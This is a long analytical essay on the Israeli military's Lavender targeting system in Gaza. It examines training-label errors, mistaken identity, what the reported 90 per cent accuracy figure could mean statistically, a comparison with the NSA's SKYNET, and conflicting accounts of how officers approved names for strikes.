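Lists with some wrong entries are common in science. Jain and colleagues mention protein chemistry, where researchers use software to identify protein fragments and accept a set rate of false matches, such as 1%. They also mention Facebook users who click "like" on posts they do not like. In their model, every negative example has the same small chance of being mislabelled as positive, whatever its features.

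If the 200 wrong entries in the invented town had been civilians picked at random, about 195 would have had the ordinary pattern and only about four the responder pattern. The responder score would have risen from 2% to 2.2%. More generally, the equations of Jain and colleagues imply that random mistakes move the scores closer together but leave people ranked by how likely they are to be militants, as long as militants are more common on the list than in the population.

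Under a loose definition of "Hamas operative", a rescue worker has a high chance of being wrongly labelled, while a baker has almost none. The people wrongly labelled therefore have habits in common, which the system can learn.

This also makes the problem hard to fix statistically. Jain and colleagues' method can estimate what share of a list is wrong because randomly mislabelled examples look like a sample of the negatives, which also make up part of the unlabelled data. Mislabelled bakers and students would fit that description, but rescue workers would not, since the responder pattern is ten times as common on the mixed list as in the town. The method would probably count them as part of the target class.

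Ordinary positive-unlabelled learning would not catch the mistake either, because it treats the list as correct and allows only for unfound members in the rest of the population. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes the equivalent in medicine, where a supposedly healthy comparison group includes undiagnosed patients.

### Mistakes that a correct list would not prevent

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender sometimes flagged residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a device that had once belonged to one. These errors had nothing to do with who was on the list. When two men shared a name, the military's data presumably attributed one man's history to the other. With a second-hand phone, the calls and chat groups were real but belonged to the previous owner.

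Names identify people poorly where large families live close together. Human Rights Watch found that source code from the military's evacuation website listed the surnames of the largest extended families in each of Gaza's 620 blocks. A nickname narrows the possibilities, but the sources said that a name and nickname together could still match the wrong man.

Phones also changed hands after Lavender had scored their owners. B. said some targets had given their phones to a son, a brother or even a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family. "These were most of the mistakes caused by Lavender," he said. In these cases the label and the score could both have been correct for the original owner, but the army followed his phone to someone else. The check B. described, listening for a male or female voice, could reveal that a man's wife had his phone, but not that his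 brother did.

B. could count only the mistakes that came to light, which may be why his claim about "most of the mistakes" makes the labels seem a smaller problem than the source from the data science team suggested. If a bomb kills a target's brother and the target later makes a call, the army may learn that it hit the wrong man. But it might never learn that a power-line repairman it killed was not an operative and had scored highly because he behaved like a rescue worker. B. also saw the policemen and rescue workers on his screen as poor uses of a bomb rather than as errors, so he may have left them out of his count.

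Facial recognition could be another source of mistaken identity. Andersin cites whistleblowers who said that biometric systems in Gaza had flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants, which led to wrongful arrests. She notes that poor lighting, movement and awkward camera angles make false matches more likely. She raises the possibility that Lavender receives some of these matches, but whether it does is unknown.

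Mistaken identity can also corrupt the training data. If a listed operative had given his phone to his civilian brother before the team collected the data, the label would be correct but the data would describe the brother's behaviour. The system would then learn from a civilian's behaviour as if it were an operative's. Confirming who holds each phone could prevent this error but would not fix a loose definition of "operative", which would require a separate change, such as removing civil defence workers from the list.

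### What is missing from the accounts of the list

The public does not know who put each person on the list, when or on what evidence, or whether anyone later reviewed the entries. The standard of proof is also unclear. Abraham's sources spoke of "known" operatives. Human Rights Watch writes of people whom the military "suspects" of ties to a militant group, which is a much lower standard. Colonel Yoav referred to "previously incriminated people", according to Israel Defense.

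His phrase is the main reason to think that an analyst examined the evidence on each person, since incrimination in the military's strict sense requires it. But this is an inference from two words in a press report of a lecture about a tool that may not have been Lavender. The IDF offers some support in a statement on its website, last updated in October 2026, where it says that its tools build on intelligence sources that analysts have "gathered, assessed, and categorized". But an analyst can categorise an intercepted call or a captured document without deciding whether every person named in it is a militant.

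The inference also fits badly with what the source from the data science team said. An analyst who cross-checked the evidence for membership of Hamas's military wing should not have incriminated someone for working in the fire service. Perhaps analysts applied the standard loosely. Perhaps the list that Yoav described in 2023 was sound, and the team later enlarged it for a system that had to find junior members. Or someone may have added a whole staff list at once, without judging each person individually. Each explanation fits the published testimony, but they imply very different amounts of human judgment in the labelling.

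The dates matter because a person listed as a Hamas member may since have left. The army says that Lavender's database is "regularly updated and its data verified". This could mean that staff recheck whether each listed person still belongs to Hamas, which would deal with old entries, or only that they correct addresses and phone numbers. Human Rights Watch found that another military dataset, on an evacuation website, contained population figures consistent with ten-year-old census data, although this is not direct evidence about Lavender.

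These gaps partly reflect who has spoken to reporters. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that most of the available information about Lavender comes from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Officers who receive a list of names have little reason to know how a data science team chose its training examples, so their silence is not evidence that the army kept no records. The army could break down the training examples labelled as operatives by occupation and date of entry, which would show how many were rescue workers or former members. It could also ask two analysts to judge the same few hundred entries separately and measure how often they agreed on who was an operative. If it has done either, it has not published the results.

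## The check of several hundred names and what 90 per cent accuracy means

According to Abraham's sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found it 90 per cent accurate in identifying a person's "affiliation with Hamas". The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. Abraham does not quote anyone who took part in the check, and no document about it is public. He also mentions "internal checks", so there may have been more than one.

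The Guardian's report of the same day also mentions a sample, a 90 per cent accuracy rate and approval for sweeping use, but it describes that use as recommending targets, while Abraham writes that officers received approval "to automatically adopt" the lists. If Lavender only made recommendations, somebody could still reject the wrong 10 per cent, whereas automatic adoption would mean the army was prepared to bomb those people by mistake. The two newspapers may have summarised the same remarks differently. Both relied on the same officers' accounts, as Fortune (2024) noted, so the Guardian's report does not independently confirm the figure.

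The military told the Guardian that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that Lavender is "simply a database", according to The Conversation. That is hard to reconcile with such a check. Staff can check a database for wrong entries, but a finding that it was 90 per cent accurate in identifying people's affiliation only makes sense if Lavender, or something connected to it, was making identifications.

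### Precision, recall and accuracy

When a system flags people as operatives, wrong flags lower its **precision**, the share of flagged people who are operatives. Missed operatives lower its **recall**, the share of all operatives whom it flags.

precision = flagged operatives / all flagged people

recall = flagged operatives / all operatives

In a hypothetical example, a system flags 1,000 people in each of two cities, and 900 of them in each city are operatives, so precision is 90 per cent in both. The first city has 1,000 operatives in total, so recall is also 90 per cent, but the second has 9,000, so the system has missed nine out of ten. Staff who reviewed 400 flagged people in each city would get about the same result and could not tell from it which city had the higher recall.

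The reported check could measure Lavender's precision but not its recall, because the sample contained nobody whom Lavender had missed. High recall would not have implied high precision. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), on software for detecting damaged buildings, gives an example in which the system finds every damaged building but has a precision of only 1.96 per cent.

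Measuring recall by reviewing unflagged people would have been impractical. Suppose Gaza had 40,000 operatives, an invented number that fits the IDF's "tens of thousands". A list of 37,000 names with 90 per cent precision would contain 33,300 of them and miss 6,700. The missed operatives would be among almost 2.3 million unflagged residents, so a random sample of 400 would include about one. It would be easier to leave some known operatives out of the training data and see how many the system flags. Nobody has said whether the army did this with Lavender.

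Precision affects civilians more directly than recall does, but the threshold connects the two. A system with low recall runs out of names while many militants remain at large, which gives officers under pressure to produce targets a reason to lower the threshold.

Both newspapers use "accuracy", which has a different technical meaning. MLVU's *Model Evaluation*, a set of lecture slides on machine learning, defines it as the proportion of all cases that a system classifies correctly, including people it correctly does not flag. By that definition, a program that flagged nobody in Gaza would be about 98 per cent accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 40,000 operatives, so an accuracy of 90 per cent would be worse than flagging nobody. The figure must therefore mean precision, which is also the only thing the reported sample could have measured. The same confusion is common elsewhere.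 *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which criticises systems for predicting crime, notes that most published algorithms have an accuracy of 85 to 95 per cent and that many of their developers do not report precision.

### How good a system would have to be

Precision of 90 per cent is hard to reach when the people sought are rare. If Gaza had 40,000 operatives and 3,700 of Lavender's 37,000 names were mistakes, the system would have wrongly flagged only about one civilian in 600. The paper on damaged buildings has a similar example, in which 5 per cent of a city's buildings are damaged. A system that finds all of them must wrongly flag fewer than 0.58 per cent of the undamaged ones to achieve 90 per cent precision. Operatives are rarer still in the Gaza example, at 1.7 per cent of residents.

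The same requirement can be written as a likelihood ratio, which is the rate of flags among the people sought divided by the rate among everyone else. In the example, the ratio is about 500. For comparison, *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses a ratio of 4.3 for predictions of violent reoffending by COMPAS, a risk tool used on American defendants.

COMPAS has a harder task than Lavender, because it predicts what people will do rather than identifying what they already are, and the army had far more data on each person. Much of the population would also have been easy to rule out. If Lavender in effect ignored women and small children and chose among, say, 500,000 men and older boys, the ratio it needed would fall to about 100. That is still a high ratio to reach with data such as chat groups and changes of address. Either Lavender was very good at separating fighters from their neighbours,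 or staff sampled a shorter and more cautiously chosen list than the one of 37,000, or the reviewers were generous about what they counted as correct.

### From several hundred names to 37,000

Even a perfectly run check leaves some uncertainty, because another random sample would have contained different people. The usual margin of error, with p for the precision found and n for the number of names, is

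1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The article gives the sample size only as "several hundred". For 400 names and a precision of 0.9, the formula gives a margin of error of 0.029, or about 3 percentage points either way. If staff repeated the check many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges calculated this way would contain the true precision. The table applies the same formula to other sample sizes and scales the results to a list of 37,000.

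| Names in the sample | Range for precision | People wrongly flagged on a list of 37,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86–94% | 2,200–5,200 |
| 400 | 87–93% | 2,600–4,800 |
| 800 | 88–92% | 2,900–4,500 |

The middle estimate is 3,700 in every row. The sample size matters little, because checking even 200 names would have been enough to show that Lavender was far better than guesswork and that a full list would contain thousands of mistakes.

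These are estimates of how many people Lavender wrongly flagged, and the army did not strike everyone on the list. An officer whom Abraham calls C. said that if an attack fell through, you moved straight on, because "you have another 36,000 waiting". *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports the military's October 2026 response to *NAZA*. The military said that former intelligence personnel usually described only the first stages of a longer process, and that Lavender assists analysts and is not a database of approved targets. If so, later stages may have removed many of the 3,700. But the 10 per cent covers only the people Lavender flagged, so it leaves out relatives and neighbours who died in strikes on correctly identified militants.

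All of these numbers assume that the list of 37,000 was as precise as the one that staff sampled. The check took place around 21 October 2023, but 37,000 was the peak of a changing total, and nobody has dated that peak. At 90 per cent precision, a list of 37,000 would contain 33,300 real operatives, so Gaza must have had at least that many. If there were only 30,000, even a system that found every one could not have exceeded 81 per cent precision on a list of that length. The army's public figure of "tens of thousands" is too vague to show whether there were at least 33,300.

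### What a lower threshold does to the figure

B. said officers lowered the threshold on days without targets. The names this added would normally have included a higher share of mistakes than the original list.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose staff sampled a list of 15,000 names and found it 90 per cent correct. Suppose the army then lowered the threshold, which added 22,000 names, and only 60 per cent of those belonged to operatives.

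| | Original list | Names added | Whole list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 15,000 | 22,000 | 37,000 |
| Operatives among them | 13,500 | 13,200 | 26,700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 1,500 | 8,800 | 10,300 |
| Precision | 90% | 60% | 72% |

Anyone who applied the old 90 per cent accuracy figure to the longer list would expect 3,700 mistakes, but there were 10,300. If Gaza had 40,000 operatives, the longer list would also have doubled recall from 34 to 67 per cent, so a commander might knowingly choose the lower threshold. But even the new average accuracy of 72 per cent would mislead an officer working through the added names, because two in five of those people were civilians.

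How steeply precision falls depends on the system. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a system that flags people who match enough suspicious attributes. Making the rule stricter very quickly reduces the number of innocent people flagged, but beyond a certain point it also starts to miss real targets, so precision improves more slowly or levels off. If Lavender's threshold had been in that range, officers could have lowered it a little without losing much precision, but they would have had to take a new sample to find out.

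Precision can also fall when the threshold stays the same, because it depends on how common operatives are among the people the system scores. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives the example of COMPAS, which has a likelihood ratio of 4.3. Its precision is 47 per cent in a group where 17.3 per cent of people reoffend violently, and the paper projects that, with the same ratio, it would be 8 per cent in a group where only 2 per cent do. In Gaza, operatives became rarer among the people left to find as the army killed those it had already identified. B. said that officers got through their targets "very quickly".

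The flagged people whom the army bombed may also have included a larger share of civilians than the full list did. "Where's Daddy?" alerted officers when a flagged person entered his home, and civilians are probably at home more often than fighters in wartime. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 flagged people are fighters, and that 30 per cent of the fighters and 90 per cent of the civilians come home in a given week. The system then reports 270 fighters and 90 civilians, so 75 per cent of the people it reports are fighters, compared with 90 per cent of the list. This is an inference from how the tracking worked, and nobody has published data on how often fighters went home. The effect would disappear if they went home as often as the flagged civilians.

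Officers also chose whom to track. One of Abraham's sources said that when the number of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative, and that in retrospect this seemed to him a serious decision. If he took them from lower in the ranking, the precision measured in the sample did not apply to them.

The army could have addressed most of these problems by sampling each range of scores separately and repeating the check after every important change. The extra work would have been modest. If an analyst needed an hour for each name, ten analysts could review 400 names in 40 hours. The plural "internal checks" leaves open that the army did something like this, but Abraham's sources describe only one sample and one result.

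### What the reviewers counted as correct

Abraham describes the 10 per cent in three ways. In his account of the check, Lavender was 90 per cent accurate in identifying "affiliation with Hamas". A few paragraphs later, he writes that the other 10 per cent were "not members of the Hamas military wing at all". At the start of the article, he refers to what the army regarded as "errors" and says Lavender occasionally marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups, or none.

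Affiliation with Hamas and membership of its military wing are different standards. Hamas ran ministries, and a clerk in one of them is affiliated with Hamas in the ordinary sense without belonging to its military wing. If the reviewers were checking for affiliation, they would have counted him as correctly identified. By the same standard, a member of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also supposed to find, would strictly have been a mistake, although it is hard to believe that anyone scored him that way. Abraham may have used "affiliation" as shorthand for membership of the military wing. He does not say which word his sources used.

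The choice of standard can matter more than the sampling error. Suppose the reviewers checked 400 people and accepted 360, or 90 per cent. If 40 of those 360 were civil employees of the Hamas government, only 320 belonged to the military wing, and precision for the military wing was 80 per cent. On a list of 37,000, the number of mistakes would double from 3,700 to 7,400. If one in nine of the accepted people on the longer list in the threshold example were also civil employees, that list's precision would drop from 72 to 64 per cent.

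Forty is an invented number, but there is some reason to think the real number was not zero. If the training data included civil defence workers, as one source said, Lavender would tend to flag more of them. If the reviewers used the same loose definition as the team, they would have marked these flags as correct. The check would then have shown that Lavender did what the team had trained it to do, but not that they had trained it on the wrong people. If the reviewers used the strict definition, flagged civil defence workers would have been among the 10 per cent counted as errors, and the check would have been a fair test of the labels as well.

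The accuracy figure also depends on how the reviewers counted people they could not decide about. Most people on the list were supposedly junior operatives, whom the army had not routinely tracked before the war, so it must have had little information on many of the sampled names. Suppose the reviewers confirmed 270 of 400 people as operatives, established that 30 were civilians, and could not decide about the remaining 100. They would report 90 per cent accuracy if they left out the 100, 67.5 per cent if they counted them as mistakes, and 92.5 per cent if they counted them as correct. Any of these figures can be reasonable if readers know which method the reviewers used. No published account mentions undecided cases.

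It is also unclear what the reviewers looked at. If a man's chat group raised his score, a reviewer who finds the same chat group in his file has learned nothing new. An intercepted call in which a commander gives the man orders would be independent evidence, unless it had also gone into the score. If the reviewers relied mostly on the material that Lavender had used, they were likely to agree with it even when it was wrong.

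The accounts also do not reveal whether the reviewers knew the scores. They presumably knew that Lavender had flagged everyone in the sample, which is itself a hint that these people were operatives. Suppose 280 of the 400 people were operatives and 120 were civilians. If the reviewers recognised all 280 and also accepted 80 of the civilians because their files looked suspicious, they would report 90 per cent when the true precision was 70 per cent. A simple precaution is to mix in some people with low scores and hide all the scores from the reviewers. If the reviewers accept many of the low scorers too, their standard is too lenient.

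The error could also go the other way, because a careful reviewer might reject a real junior fighter whose file contained no proof. If 380 of the 400 were operatives and the reviewers could confirm only 360, they would report 90 per cent and underestimate Lavender's accuracy by five points. The 90 per cent is therefore best understood as the rate at which some reviewers agreed with Lavender, and how close it is to Lavender's actual accuracy depends on how they worked.

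Strikes could in principle provide a second estimate of accuracy. In the October 2026 response that Ben Kimon reports, the military said it assesses the aftermath of its strikes, including unintended harm to civilians, and that this had led it to review hundreds of incidents. If investigators established in each case whether the intended target was a militant, they could compare the result with the 90 per cent figure. But the army presumably reviews incidents because something may have gone wrong, so they are not a random sample of strikes. The response also does not include an error rate.

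### A comparison with SKYNET

Leaked documents reveal more about how the US National Security Agency (NSA) tested a similar system. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) is a set of slides, dated 5 June 2012, that the former contractor Edward Snowden took from the agency. The slides describe an attempt to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan by scanning about 55 million phone identifiers for behaviour like that of known couriers. The system used 80 features of how people phoned and travelled.

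The NSA had seven known couriers. Its analysts left out each one in turn, trained the system on the other six, and tested whether it could pick out the seventh among 100,000 random Pakistani phones. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target. When they set the threshold so that the system missed half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random phones.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false-alarm rate of 0.18 per cent, applied to 55 million, gives about 99,000 false alarms. The analysts later enlarged the training data and reduced the rate to 0.008 per cent, or 4,400 false alarms. If there had been 1,000 couriers in the data, an invented and probably generous number, the improved version would have found 500 of them, and about one in ten flagged phones would have belonged to a courier.

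Patrick Ball, who leads research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which compiles statistics on abuses, criticised the test in 2016. ZME Science quotes him as saying that there are "very few 'known terrorists'" for training and testing, and that the NSA's assessment of the system was worthless if the agency used the same records for both. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* omits this condition and reports that a flaw in the training makes the results unsound.

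According to the slides, the analysts held each courier out of the training data before looking for him, so the conditional part of Ball's objection does not apply to the couriers. It is less clear whether they trained and tested the system on the same 100,000 random phones. If they did, the system had already been trained to classify those phones as harmless, and 0.18 per cent is too optimistic. Ball's other point holds either way. With only seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the recall by 14 percentage points, so "half" is a very rough estimate.

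How the NSA obtained its extra training data is also relevant to Lavender. Analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number could thus become a training example partly because it moved as analysts expected a courier to move. With the extra data, the measured false alarm rate fell to less than a twentieth of its previous level, but the new version ranked the held-out couriers slightly lower.

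When the analysts ran the system on all 55 million phones, 21 of the 500 highest scorers were already "tasked", meaning that the agency had selected them for surveillance. Chance would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track", and it does show that the system had found a real pattern. But people under surveillance are not necessarily couriers, and the slides do not show that anyone investigated the other 479. The highest-scoring person who had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore worked for the news network Al Jazeera. The slides also label him a member of al-Qaeda but give no evidence. A reporter who covers militants may well travel and make calls in much the same way as their couriers.

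The reported Israeli check was a better test of precision than the NSA's. Abraham's sources say the Israeli army took a random sample of the people it had flagged and checked who they were, and the sample reportedly had several hundred cases. The NSA apparently did not do this, and estimated false alarms by assuming that random phones belonged to innocent people. Its test was stronger on recall, although it estimated that badly, from seven people.

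Ball's warning about reusing records could still apply to the check. The people whose data trained Lavender would presumably receive high scores. If staff left them on the list, some of the sampled names belonged to people the army already counted as operatives, and the reviewers would have accepted those names almost automatically. Suppose 100 of the 400 names were known positives and the reviewers accepted them all. To reach 90 per cent overall, they needed to accept only 260 of the 300 new names, or 87 per cent. If half the sample were known positives, the figure for new names would be 80 per cent. Abraham writes that staff sampled targets "selected by the AI system", which suggests new names but does not rule out old ones.

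People also used the two systems' results differently. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* reports that the science writer Martin Robbins questioned whether the NSA's output ever served as a basis for strikes, and says such analysis was more likely one source of intelligence among several. The slides don't connect any score to a particular strike, so the title of the Privacy International page goes well beyond the evidence. Popular Science also warned that the slides were years old and that the NSA could since have refined or abandoned the system. By contrast, officers who used Lavender say that people died because of its output, although the military disputes their description of the process.

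### The officers who defended the statistics

Some of the people who told Abraham about the 10 per cent error rate thought it acceptable. "It has proven itself," B. said of Lavender. B., who said he too had lost people on 7 October, argued that a statistical approach "sets you to a certain norm and standard", and he trusted it more than a grieving soldier's judgment. Another source explained the policy by saying that with so many targets, an officer might not know whether the machine was right about a particular person, but "you know that statistically it's fine".

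A serious argument for using a system checked this way is that angry and exhausted people make mistakes, and usually nobody takes a random sample of their decisions to count them. A random sample prevents staff from choosing the cases that make a system look good, and it produces an error rate that a commander can compare with a limit set in advance. If human analysts working at the same speed would have been wrong 20 per cent of the time, a system with a 10 per cent error rate would have put fewer civilians on the list.

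But nobody has published an error rate for human analysts, either for the slow incrimination of earlier years or for the first two weeks of this war. B. compared Lavender with a grieving soldier who decides alone, which is an easy standard to beat. Before the war, several people reportedly had to examine each target, which protected against one person's anger. That procedure was far too slow for tens of thousands of names, so the defence depends on the assumption that the army had to pursue junior militants in such numbers. The source who said that there was no time in war to incriminate every target took this for granted.

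The defence also requires the threshold to stay fixed. B. praised the norm that statistics provide, but he also said that officers lowered the threshold when targets ran out. A check at one threshold supports relying on the system only at that threshold. After officers lowered it, "statistically it's fine" was an assumption until somebody checked another sample. None of Abraham's sources mentions a minimum precision below which the army would have stopped using the lists.

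Even where the 90 per cent figure was right, it was an average over a list. It gives the chance that a flagged man is an operative only if nobody knows anything more about him. If his file shows that he drives an ambulance, or that he bought his phone second-hand in September, the chance changes. The army often held further information on the individual, and an officer could have looked at it before approving the name.

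## Officers' and the army's accounts of how names were approved

According to Abraham's sources, after the army adopted Lavender's lists, officers no longer had to find out why the system had marked a man as a militant or read the raw intelligence behind that choice. The sources said the army essentially asked them to treat the system's choice as an order. They did not describe a ban on checking, so an officer could presumably still open a file that worried him, but how often anyone did so is unknown.

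The military gives a very different account, saying that an analyst must examine each target independently. Both accounts may be partly right, because the military mostly describes its written rules, while the officers describe what they did in the autumn of 2023.

### From checking the machine to checking a voice

Officer B. gave the fullest description of how officers' approval of names changed. At first, he said, they "did checks to ensure that the machine didn't get confused". Later they relied on the automatic system and checked only that the target was a man. He said this became the protocol once they realised Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time.

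B. did not describe the early checks. The word "confused" suggests that officers were looking for mistaken identity, such as two men with the same name. If that was all they looked for, even the fuller check would not have caught the error if Lavender had identified a rescue worker by the correct name but rated him as a militant.

The date of the change is also unclear. Abraham says the army gave general approval to use Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the sample check, while B. said only "at some point". B. also told Abraham how many civilian deaths the army allowed in the first week for each junior militant marked by AI, so the army was apparently already striking people Lavender had flagged. This fits the claim that Lavender was then an auxiliary tool, provided that officers were still doing their fuller checks.

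The army chose to check each target's sex because it assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Officers apparently listened to the target on the phone, since B. remarked that it does not take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He said he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and did dozens a day. He thought he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

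The claim that officers checked only whether a target was male has somewhat better support than the 20-second figure. Abraham attributes it to more than one source, and they said this check was the only human supervision before the army bombed the homes of suspected junior militants. The 20-second figure is B.'s estimate, from memory, of the time he spent on each target, and other officers may have been slower or faster.

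B. also said of the people they bombed, "We didn't go through them one by one", and explained that officers put everything into automated systems. Taken literally, this contradicts his claim that he spent 20 seconds on each. He may have meant that nobody examined each person closely, or have been describing a different period.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, which ten officers could finish in less than three working days. If analysts spent an hour on each name, a hundred of them working ten hours a day would need 37 days. The one-hour figure is invented, and properly incriminating a man whom Israel had never tracked might take far longer. Still, there were options between a 20-second check and the years of work that the pre-war procedure would have needed.

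If B.'s "dozens" of names a day meant 60, he spent 20 minutes a day checking them at 20 seconds each. At five minutes each, the checks would have taken five hours. He probably had other duties, and he did say that the short check saved a lot of time. But the officer who defended the policy to Abraham said the army did not want to invest manpower in junior militants. By that account, the army kept the check short because it placed little value on junior targets, and not only because its officers lacked time.

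Officers decided separately whom to track, seemingly with even less supervision. One officer added some 1,200 people to a tracking system in one day, on his own initiative. He told Abraham that relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels". Another source described copying and pasting from the target system's lists, and called it "broad hunting".

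Listening to 1,200 voices for 20 seconds each would have taken the officer six hours and 40 minutes. Perhaps colleagues had already approved the names, or someone checked each man later, when the system reported him at home. If neither happened, these people were put on a tracking list based on their scores, without even a check that they were male. Once a man was in the system, his arrival at home would bring him to a targeting officer's attention, though adding him did not authorise a strike.

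### What a check for women can catch

The invented sample of 400 names in the previous section contained 360 operatives and 40 errors. Suppose four of the 40 errors are women. The check removes them and leaves 396 names, of which 360 are operatives, so precision rises from 90 to 90.9 per cent. The check finds none of the other 36 errors because they are men.

| Women among the 40 errors | Names left after the check | Precision after the check | Wrongly flagged men left |
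|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 90% | 40 |
| 4 | 396 | 90.9% | 36 |
| 20 | 380 | 94.7% | 20 |

The last row would apply if Lavender's errors fell equally on men and women. That is unlikely, because the known positives were presumably almost all men, and the army could easily have given the system each person's sex as a feature. Most of the women still flagged would then be using a phone that the data linked to a man. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged was a woman, the check would have removed 370 women from a list of 37,000 with 90 per cent precision, and left 3,330 wrongly flagged men on it.

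Checking for a male voice does not exclude men who were listed because of a loose definition of "Hamas operative". A policeman, a rescue worker or a militant's brother would also pass.

For comparison, suppose an analyst reads the file on each of the 400 people, recognises half of the 40 errors, and wrongly rejects 18 of the 360 operatives for lack of proof. That leaves 342 operatives among 362 names, a precision of 94.5 per cent. This halves the number of people wrongly approved, although the improvement again looks small as a percentage. Losing 18 real targets may be part of the reason that officers under pressure for more names preferred a check that rejected so few.

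Officers could also have used the number of women on the list to detect other errors, because a fault in the data that puts a woman on the list will often put men on it too. If they had found four women in every 400 names one week and 12 the next, the number of wrongly flagged men would probably have risen as well, and they should have taken a new sample. Counting the women would have taken almost no effort, but nobody has said whether the officers did so.

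### What the army says its rules required

The IDF published its response to the Guardian on its own website. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of people the army could attack. The IDF also wrote that its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions.

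The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) includes an opening sentence that is missing from the army's page. In it, the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and said others reflected a "flawed understanding" of its directives and of international law. The IDF did not say which claims were which, so readers cannot tell whether it was denying that short checks took place or objecting to how journalists interpreted them.

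In a statement to Abraham, an army spokesperson denied that the army used AI to incriminate targets and described the systems as "auxiliary tools that assist officers in the process of incrimination", the military's term for the disputed step. The spokesperson said an analyst had to examine each target independently in any case.

In its longer explanation from June 2024, since updated, the IDF refers to a standard operating procedure that binds all intelligence officers. It adds that being in the Lavender database "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify someone as a terrorist whom the army may target.

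A ban on relying "solely" on the Lavender database is easy to satisfy, because an officer who has a name from it and a male voice on the phone is not, strictly speaking, relying on it alone. The requirement for an independent examination is much harder to meet, because a man's voice is no evidence that he belongs to an armed group. For the Gospel, its system for buildings, the IDF says this examination requires the analyst to look into the basis and validity of each suggestion, using the sources behind it. It gives no similar instructions for Lavender, which it does not describe as making suggestions. The operating procedure is secret, so outsiders do not know whether it sets a minimum amount of evidence for approving a name.

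An intelligence official told the Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that an officer has to sign off on any recommendation from the army's "big data processing" systems. B.'s account is consistent with this, since he was an officer and did sign off. An officer could meet this requirement after an hour of reading or 20 seconds of listening.

The army's description of the Gospel in November 2023 was similarly ambiguous. According to The Washington Times (2024), the military described the goal on its website as a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. An analyst who always agreed with a poor machine would produce the same match as a careful analyst working with an excellent one. To distinguish these cases, the army would have to record the analyst's identification before showing him the machine's recommendation.

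### Approving a name and authorising a strike

B. said that once he had checked that a flagged person was a man, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The 20 seconds he spent therefore covered the approval of the name, not the whole decision to attack. The summary at the start of Abraham's article obscures this distinction by describing a source who gave each target about 20 seconds "before authorizing a bombing".

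Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were likely incorrect. Citing the Washington Post's investigation, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. They are probably right that a strike involved more than one quick decision, but that does not refute B.'s account of approving names. A commander who accepted a 10 per cent error rate could also have accepted a 20-second check.

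The following table sets the army's description of its procedure beside what Abraham's sources said about suspected junior militants early in the war.

| Step | The army's written procedure | What the officers described |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person | A trained analyst examines the intelligence; a database entry is not enough | Officers took names from Lavender's list |
| Approve the name | An authorised intelligence officer approves the target | An officer checked that the target was male |
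| Track him | The published explanation does not cover this step | Fairly junior officers could add people to the tracking systems |
| Authorise the strike | A commander weighs each strike individually | The army set a fixed limit on civilian deaths for all junior targets |

The officers and the army directly contradict each other on the last step, deciding how many civilian deaths to accept. Two sources told Abraham that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, without examining each case. B. said that the limit was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not make such assessments categorically. The Washington Times reported that, on the day of publication, a military spokesman denied that the army had automatically approved anyone for attack with 15 to 20 expected casualties. A fixed limit is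 not quite the same as automatic approval, since a commander could still refuse a strike below it. But assessing each strike individually and applying one number to everyone of low rank are different procedures, and at most one of them can describe how the army usually worked.

Even a careful commander might not have caught a wrong name at this stage. He weighs the military value of killing the target against the expected harm to civilians, and he assumes that the target is a militant. If the man is actually a power line repairman, the strike has no military value, but the commander will discover this only if he rechecks the officer's decision that the man is a militant.

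### Elliott's attempt to reconcile the accounts

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argued in Opinio Juris in April 2024 that the army and the newspapers' sources disagree less than they seem to. He wrote that the army correctly describes the purpose of its tools and how its targeting process is supposed to work, while the sources describe how officers used the tools during the war. He suggested that the army built Lavender to help analysts but came to use it to validate targets under the pressure of an unexpected war. He also pointed out that the IDF had not explicitly denied the 20-second review.

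Earlier statements by Israeli officers support the first half of his argument. Colonel Yoav said in his 2023 lecture, footage of which Abraham obtained, that "eventually, people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and that the army strongly emphasized this. He spoke before the wartime surge in targets.

For the second half, Elliott relied partly on the speed of the bombing. The Israeli air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Starting from Tal Mimran's estimate that the army had at most about 50 lawyers for this work, Elliott guessed that around ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each would then have had to review a new target roughly every 17 minutes, and he found it implausible that they could do so diligently.

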